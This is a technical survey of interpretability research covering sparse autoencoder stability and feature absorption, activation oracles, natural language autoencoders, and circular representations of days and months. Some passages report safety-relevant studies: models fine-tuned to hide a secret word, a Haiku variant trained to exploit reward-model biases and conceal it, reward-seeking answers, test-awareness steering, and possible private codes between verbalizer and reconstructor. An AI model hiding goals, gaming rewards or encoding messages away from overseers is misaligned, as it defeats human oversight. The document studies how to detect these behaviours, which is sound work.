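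Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

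Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fired less often, but the fourfold difference in number more than made up for that. The labels mentioned parts of words for 39% of unstable latents but only 11% of stable ones.

The unstable latents from different runs covered much the same subspace, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several sets of directions can describe the activity in such a subspace about equally well, and that the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns. They tested this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time, which shows that this mechanism can make latents unstable. In GPT-2,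 however, the shared subspace has an effective size of about 60% of all dimensions, so lying in it only weakly constrains a latent's direction.

Agreement between runs also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, but many labels still scored well.

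Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since every run has the same objective and may make the same mistake. In the GPT-2 comparison, ReLU SAEs were the most consistent, with 81% stable latents, but their explained variance was 0.83, against 0.89 for TopK SAEs at about the same sparsity. The objective can also favour a dictionary in which a latent has systematic gaps.

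### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model has a feature for animals, with direction a, and one for elephants, with a perpendicular direction e. Each has strength 1 when present. Elephants appear on 5% of tokens and other animals on 15%. If an SAE has one latent for each feature, the animal latent fires on 20% of tokens and the elephant latent on 5%, so an average of 0.25 latents are active per token.

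The SAE can be sparser if it gives the elephant latent the direction a + e, which is exactly what an elephant token contains. The animal latent then no longer has to fire on elephant tokens. The encoder can keep it off by measuring along a − e, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for elephants. The average number of active latents falls to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and the reconstruction is still exact.

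Training a ReLU SAE with a penalty on strengths also favors the merged direction. That direction has length √2, so when it is scaled to length 1, its latent fires at strength 1.41 on an elephant, compared with a total of 2 for the two separate latents. The average penalty falls from 0.25λ to about 0.22λ.

This is called feature absorption. The "animal" latent now misses a quarter of all animal tokens, and someone who reads only its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect it. The misses don't show up in the reconstruction either, because another latent supplies the animal direction on those tokens.

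*A is for Absorption* studied absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, using the first letters of words. One latent seems to fire on words that begin with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. To measure how often broad latents split into narrower ones, the paper also predicted the first letter from the best single latent and then from the best two. The second latent hardly helped for N but improved the prediction a lot for L, which suggests that detecting L was split between two latents.

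Larger dictionaries can also merge features that have no hierarchy. For example, if each text is in one of four languages and on one of five topics, nine latents can describe every text with two active at a time. An SAE with 20 latents could instead learn one for each combination, such as "French and law", and would need only one active at a time. The 20 latents would look more detailed but contain no more information than the nine.

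Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for missed and merged features in SAEs of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Latents that resembled existing ones mostly increased the error unless the researchers removed the existing ones, because the SAE otherwise counted the same information twice. Some resembled several existing latents at once, which suggests merging.

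Leask and colleagues split the latents of one SAE into parts by training a second SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It split the Albert Einstein latent into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

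Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The evidence that larger SAEs contain mixtures is good, but it is less clear that there are no indivisible features underneath. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the parts listed for Einstein would also fit other German physicists. The unexplained variance could include a feature specific to Einstein. The Einstein latent would then be like the elephant latent, which combines a specific feature and its broader categories in one direction.

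### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that there could be a single set of true features even though different SAEs find different ones. The paper assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength, and that the directions are distinct enough to recover the strengths from the sum.

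They then prove that this description is unique in a strong sense if features can combine and vary in strength freely. No other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer entries needs at least 2K at a time for some inputs. Roughly, a single entry for "tree beside a pavement" makes the dictionary smaller, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second entry to remove the pavement.

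In the language example, if we assume that "French" and "law" always have strength 1, the merged latent reproduces them exactly and the SAE gains by using it. But if their strengths vary independently, no single direction can reproduce all the combinations, so merging makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Their second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. An SAE with m latents should recover every feature whose frequency is above a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. As the SAE grows, it should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed grows only with √m. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that number is 362 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger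 share of features than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also requires the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. SAEs can fall well short of the error requirement. On the planted features of Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four designs stopped at about 0.67, although the true dictionary could have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The theorem also allows any rule for choosing the active latents, whereas an SAE must choose them with a one-layer encoder, which the interference calculation suggests is a serious restriction.

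A third theorem covers hierarchies such as animals and elephants. A large enough SAE should have one latent that fires on all animals and another that fires on elephants. But the proof allows the elephant feature to be stronger than the animal feature, whereas the two were always equal in the absorption example. If a token has elephant at strength 1 and animal at 0.6, a latent that merged the two would add too much "animal", and the SAE couldn't subtract the excess because strengths can't be negative. Whether absorption disappears in large SAEs therefore depends partly on how the strengths vary in real models.

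Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theorems: latents in small SAEs should persist in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features. They tested these predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, using activations from two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector.

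Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger sizes, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Comparing when the latents fired gave figures of 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. As a baseline, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similar data alone don't explain the agreement.

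For the third prediction, they used spelling, geography and biological species, where they knew which categories contain which. On average, the two largest sizes recovered every level best. The letter "a" is the clearest example, and the table shows how often the latent that best detected an initial "a" fired on inputs beginning with each pair of letters.

| Latents in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
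|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent for "a", and each one's direction included part of the direction for "a". At 131,072 latents, the general latent reappeared alongside specific ones. Someone who had tested only dictionaries of up to 2,048 latents would have concluded that larger dictionaries just split features more and more finely.

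Peng and colleagues also increased the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. When they gave the small SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This could also explain the mixtures that Leask and colleagues found, since even their largest GPT-2 SAE used only about 44 latents at a time.

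Allowing more active latents may reduce stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number in TopK SAEs from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. The two studies used different models and measured different kinds of agreement, so their results don't contradict each other, but it's hard to say which setting is right.

The theory's predictions could have failed, and they mostly held, but Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual streams. An embedding is a model's final output, and no later layers process it, so these experiments can't show that a model uses the features. The largest SAEs for the two models shared about 11,000 latents that fired on similar inputs, including one for mechanical bearings. The models may have features in common, or some of the agreement may come from the texts, because any reasonable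 summary of them might separate out bearings. SAEs trained on embeddings from an untrained model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Random baselines show how well an SAE can score without learning much. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides the opposite comparison, a dictionary built with knowledge of the task. The paper uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and what information they pass on.

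Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. They then approximated an activation as a sum:

average activation + u(once = Mary) + u(twice = John) + u(order)

Each u is a difference between two averages. For example, u(once = Mary) is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the name that appears once, minus the average over all sentences.

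Two tests checked whether the dictionary captures the information the model needs. The first replaced the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" survived. The second kept only the average activation and whatever the reconstruction had missed, which should remove the preference if the dictionary has captured the relevant information. The supervised dictionaries did well on both.

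The same tests work for an SAE, and so does a test of control, in which the researchers try to change one attribute without changing the others. With the supervised dictionary they subtract one name's vector and add another's, and with an SAE they change a few latents. The SAE can pass without containing the same directions as the supervised dictionary, as long as its own dictionary is equally useful.

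Some SAEs trained on sentences from this task edited the attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary. The newer designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, did best (a Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly). SAEs trained on general text also had interpretable latents for the task. But the SAEs tended to spread what looks like one concept over many latents.

This is better evidence for SAEs than a high label score, because the edits have to produce a specific change in the output. But the evidence is narrow, since the activations came from attention heads in one small model and the best editing results came from SAEs trained only on this kind of sentence. The test also depends on which attributes are chosen, and Makelov and colleagues could choose well because others had already worked out how the model does the task.

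## Describing activations in ordinary language

Even a good sparse autoencoder leaves people with a list of labelled latents to piece together. Other methods train a language model, called a verbalizer, to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but a language model can write a convincing sentence about almost anything, including an activation it describes incorrectly.

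### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models by training a copy of each model to read the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

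h → h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about what a chatbot had been instructed to do, such as talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

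The researchers then tested the oracles on information that was missing from the text. One test used the Taboo models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. On prompts that didn't mention the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

Researchers can only train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, and nearly all of those answers come from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that many of the questions about instructions require details that the activations probably don't contain, which teaches the oracle to guess or stay vague. These questions are also about what a prompt contains, whereas researchers mostly want to know about the model's reasoning.

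*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when asked for them. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation, called text inversion, in which the oracle works out the words near the activation and answers from those, as anyone who had read the text could.

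To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle gets only activations from the first part. This change raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes, such as reading five layers at once, raised it to 0.44. The improved oracles still frequently gave made-up answers. On a Taboo test, single answers from an oracle were right 47% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but only a fifth of the cases had such an answer.

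### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores a description of an activation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, and needs no questions or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

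The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that receives the activation in place of one token's embedding. It generates a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It takes z as input, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last activation into a reconstruction ĥ. All activations are first scaled to length 1.

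The researchers begin training with a warm start, because a verbalizer that is just a plain copy has never had a middle-layer activation as an input and writes nonsense. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses. This stage typically reaches an explained variance of 0.3–0.4.

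The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description earns a reward of

−‖h − ĥ‖²

In practice, the researchers use a logarithm of the error. Training makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. The finished NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6–0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable.

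### Known answers and hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as the topic of a text. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only a little: on classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that the descriptions contain anything that the text doesn't.

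Another worry is that the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, because they train together. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so little of the information depends on paragraph order or exact wording.

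But a paraphrase keeps names and claims, including false claims. If the pair used the name of a particular king to mean "Korean history", the code would survive both paraphrase and translation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small models trained on template stories, where every fact is known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for codes than paraphrasing.

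The descriptions also agreed well with the SAE latents active on the same activations. This agreement mostly supports the descriptions' general themes, because latents tend to represent broader concepts than the claims in a description.

### Turning an edited description into a steering vector

To test whether the model uses the information in a description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions is a steering vector:

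Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

where AR is the reconstructor. They rescale Δ and add it to the model's activation.

The researchers tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit, which fits earlier Jacobian lens evidence that Claude models plan their rhymes. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers applied the NLA to the layer where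 earlier work had located the planning.

Since "mouse" and "house" both appeared in the edited text, the vector may just make the model more likely to write those words. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered at a single token of the system prompt. This made odd answers much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector.

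The vector evidently affects how the model handles the reward. It's less clear that the model came to expect a penalty. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, so erasing the information about the reward would have the same result as reversing it. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

### How much of a description is false

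NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in Opus 4.6 descriptions with the original text. About 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that was not in the passage.

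Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes. They also tried using the reconstructor to check single claims. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the test is too noisy to rely on for any one claim.

Dingeto ran a similar test on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and very little on individual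 facts.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the input text. Yet a language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The 76–93% range somewhat overstates how often the descriptions are wrong, because a description that correctly reported a planned rhyme would count as unsupported if the rhyme wasn't in the text yet.

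Studies disagree on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78–0.96 between explained variance and an index that also counts writing defects. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

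Lek and colleagues also show that the reward can ignore a true and informative claim. If activations have length 1, the smallest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖E[h | z]‖

so only the average of the activations that fit z matters. Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still zero and the error is still 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of confabulation. It still doesn't reward truth directly.

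In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims, using a language model to check them against the text. Adding this reward for fifty steps at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate. Using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Such a reward can only cover claims that can be checked against the text, and a natural language autoencoder is least needed for those claims.

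### Starting from false statements

Since the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, the finished descriptions might reflect those guesses more than the activations. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changing only what Claude wrote.

The first change added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. This makes sense, because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never varies can't help to identify an activation. Metaphors about Carthage placed throughout the summaries disappeared almost as completely.

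The researchers then asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model scored the finished NLAs' claims for plausibility, meaning agreement with the text, and could give partial credit.

| Warm start | Final explained variance | Plausibility before reinforcement learning | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

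The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA's claims were more often true, but they too became less plausible during training, and by the end only 7.6% were plausible. That is close to the 7% of claims that Lek and colleagues found supported in Anthropic's own NLA for the same model, so the low figure probably isn't due to a mistake in the training.

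The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a small amount of true information is enough for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The other is that the false statements depend on the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood implies. This would be a code like the ones Dingeto found. The experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes.

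A reader replied that NLAs were at an early stage and that the warm start and the evaluation could be improved. The reader also asked what would happen with a purely mechanical warm start. The researchers warm-started another NLA by training it to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, it reached 0.67, the same as a new normal NLA, and wrote invented passages that often had the right subject or tone and the right last word.

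The main limitation is that all these results come from one small, fairly old model, with training on 20,000 documents compared with Anthropic's 100,000. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, even though its explained variance was only 0.61, so the very low plausibility may be specific to small models. If anything, the comparison with Opus strengthens the case against using explained variance as a measure of truth.

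Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. If a museum put the wrong artist's name beside every painting, the names would still identify the paintings to anyone who had learned the system. An explained variance of 0.7 suggests that a description as a whole accounts for much of the activation, at least for the reconstructor, but it provides very little evidence about whether any particular sentence is true.

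### Reading the activation or guessing

A verbalizer's description of an activation may be true without reflecting anything the original model computed. The verbalizer might have recovered the input text from the activation and made its own inferences from it, or used facts stored in its own weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a language model the original text and no activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text, the same as a trained verbalizer that read the activations.

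The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people and had a verbalizer answer questions about those people from the model's activations. When the facts matched the associations of each person's name, the verbalizer got 72% of home countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3%, and with made-up names and made-up countries it got none. They also taught the facts only to the verbalizer. It then gave the taught answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the model whose activations it was reading had never learned them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question seems to have had at most ten possible answers.

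Verbalizers with broader training do better. On a similar test with shuffled facts, the activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues scored about 14% on open models, where untrained copies scored 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The best possible score is unknown, since the activations for a name may not contain all the facts the model could recall if asked.

The Taboo models provide stronger evidence, because neither the text nor the verbalizer's training contains the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining, to twelve such models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. Some of these could still be guesses, because the models give hints and a verbalizer might guess the word from them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez,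 Barmina and colleagues, 2026) verbalized the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtraction should remove much of what the text alone contributes.

Anthropic's best-known success at uncovering a model's secret is harder to interpret. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. This version then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An NLA sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training texts never mentioned it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the verbalizer from the same version of Haiku, already trained on the documents about the study, so the name could have come from the verbalizer rather than the activations.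 That may not matter to auditors, but it would be much stronger evidence about the activations if a verbalizer built from the original Haiku 3.5 also named the study.

Researchers can also distinguish reading from guessing by changing the activation while keeping the prompt fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector for the idea of being tested to the activations of Opus 4.6, and the descriptions mentioned tests more often. Subtracting the vector made them mention tests less often, even on evaluations where the model never wrote about being tested. The verbalizer can evidently read this direction when someone strengthens it. The experiment doesn't show whether its descriptions of an unsteered model are right, because the verbalizer can usually recognize a test prompt as a test too.

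Bazzani and Mossing looked for information in a model's activations that the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a good enough model can get this information from the text. The experiment suggests that Qwen's activations contain conclusions that don't normally appear in its answers, although the verbalizer could also have learned to draw them during the NLA's training. A copy of Qwen trained to summarize the text directly would be a useful comparison.

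Every score rose in the first 100 training steps, but with longer training the score for a book's period fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops such information when other details improve the reconstruction more.

A description might also help predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested which prompt changes affected them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the effects of such changes from the transcript, with or without help from an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

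None of the three tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. This is a hard test for any tool, because Opus 4.8 could already infer a lot from the whole transcript. Verbalizers did help in the Taboo tests, where the transcript omitted the answer by design.

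## Circles, curved surfaces and other structure that single directions miss

Latents and sentences describe an activation one item at a time, without showing how the possible values of a concept relate to one another. These relations matter for some concepts, such as the days of the week, which form a loop. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and seven evenly spaced points can preserve this on a circle but not on a line.

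### The week as a circle

Count Monday as day 0 and put day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neighbouring days are then 2π/7, or about 51 degrees, apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Projecting onto any other single direction also puts some distant days close together.

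On this circle, adding days is rotation. Adding four days to Friday (day 4) rotates the point by 4 × 2π/7, which puts it eight steps from Monday (day 0). Eight steps is one full turn plus one step, so the answer is Tuesday, and the calculation needs no separate rule for starting a new week.

Steering along a single direction moves an activation in a straight line, which cuts across the circle. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. It matches no day, since its dot product is 0.20 with Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 with Monday and Thursday, compared with 1 for each day with itself. The point halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday has a dot product of 0.90 with both Tuesday and Wednesday.

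Any two unrelated features give a two-dimensional picture when plotted against each other, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature really needs several dimensions. A feature doesn't need them if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split in either way. On a unit circle, the coordinates aren't independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and they are active together, because both are nonzero at most angles. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so the researchers score how far a feature is from splitting. The scores are statistical and don't test whether the model uses the feature.

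### Three ways to find a shape

Researchers can find such shapes without choosing a concept in advance by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many latents that point in different directions around it, because if only two latents spanned its plane, most points would need both. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the researchers' scores, and each formed a circle in the right order. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

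If the concept is known, researchers can average the activations for each value, such as each day, and compute the principal components of the averages. They can also predict a shape and fit a linear map to it. For days, Engels and colleagues minimised

Σ ‖P W h − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖²

where W reduces the activation to its top five principal components and P maps those to the plane.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

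Engels and colleagues tested three models that have the circles on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles doesn't mean that a model can calculate with them.

To test whether the larger models use the circle, the researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's ideal position and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. When they tried positions across the plane, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

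These results are good evidence that the models read the day from this plane, but they don't show that the models add by rotating within it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds six to August's number, 8, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The sum forms at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the resulting month appears at that token reliably only from layers 22–25.

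When the researchers patched part of the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 or 114. Patches of this kind produced the predicted sum, or a number 100 above it, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Patching in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced February.

The sums lie on circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Steering these circles changed the answers about days and months, although the researchers had to multiply the radius by 10. The model's mistakes also fit this account. On questions within one cycle, most mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the year or week, as with two months after December. Rotation around a 12-month circle would not explain why those questions are harder.

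### Counting characters on a curve

A curved representation plays a more direct part in how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. Predicting the next break requires a count of the characters already in the current line.

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but the count did not lie along a single direction. The average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

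The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would multiply them and keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. When the counts lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate them so that 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50, and the dot product is highest just before the limit. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

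Ablating the curve's subspace did much damage only where the next token was a line break. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count, 42, with the averages for other counts. Making this replacement only within the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had a moderate effect.

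### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish different ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold (a curve, surface or similar shape in more dimensions). A few latents can span the whole subspace and jointly represent every point. For a circle, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, with at most two active at once. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the curve, which the researchers call tiling. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, represent the days exactly with only one active at a time, so a strong sparsity penalty favours this arrangement.

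In artificial data with known shapes, small groups of SAE latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer active, the SAE broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it used many redundant latents. SAEs trained on language models showed a mixture of these two behaviors.

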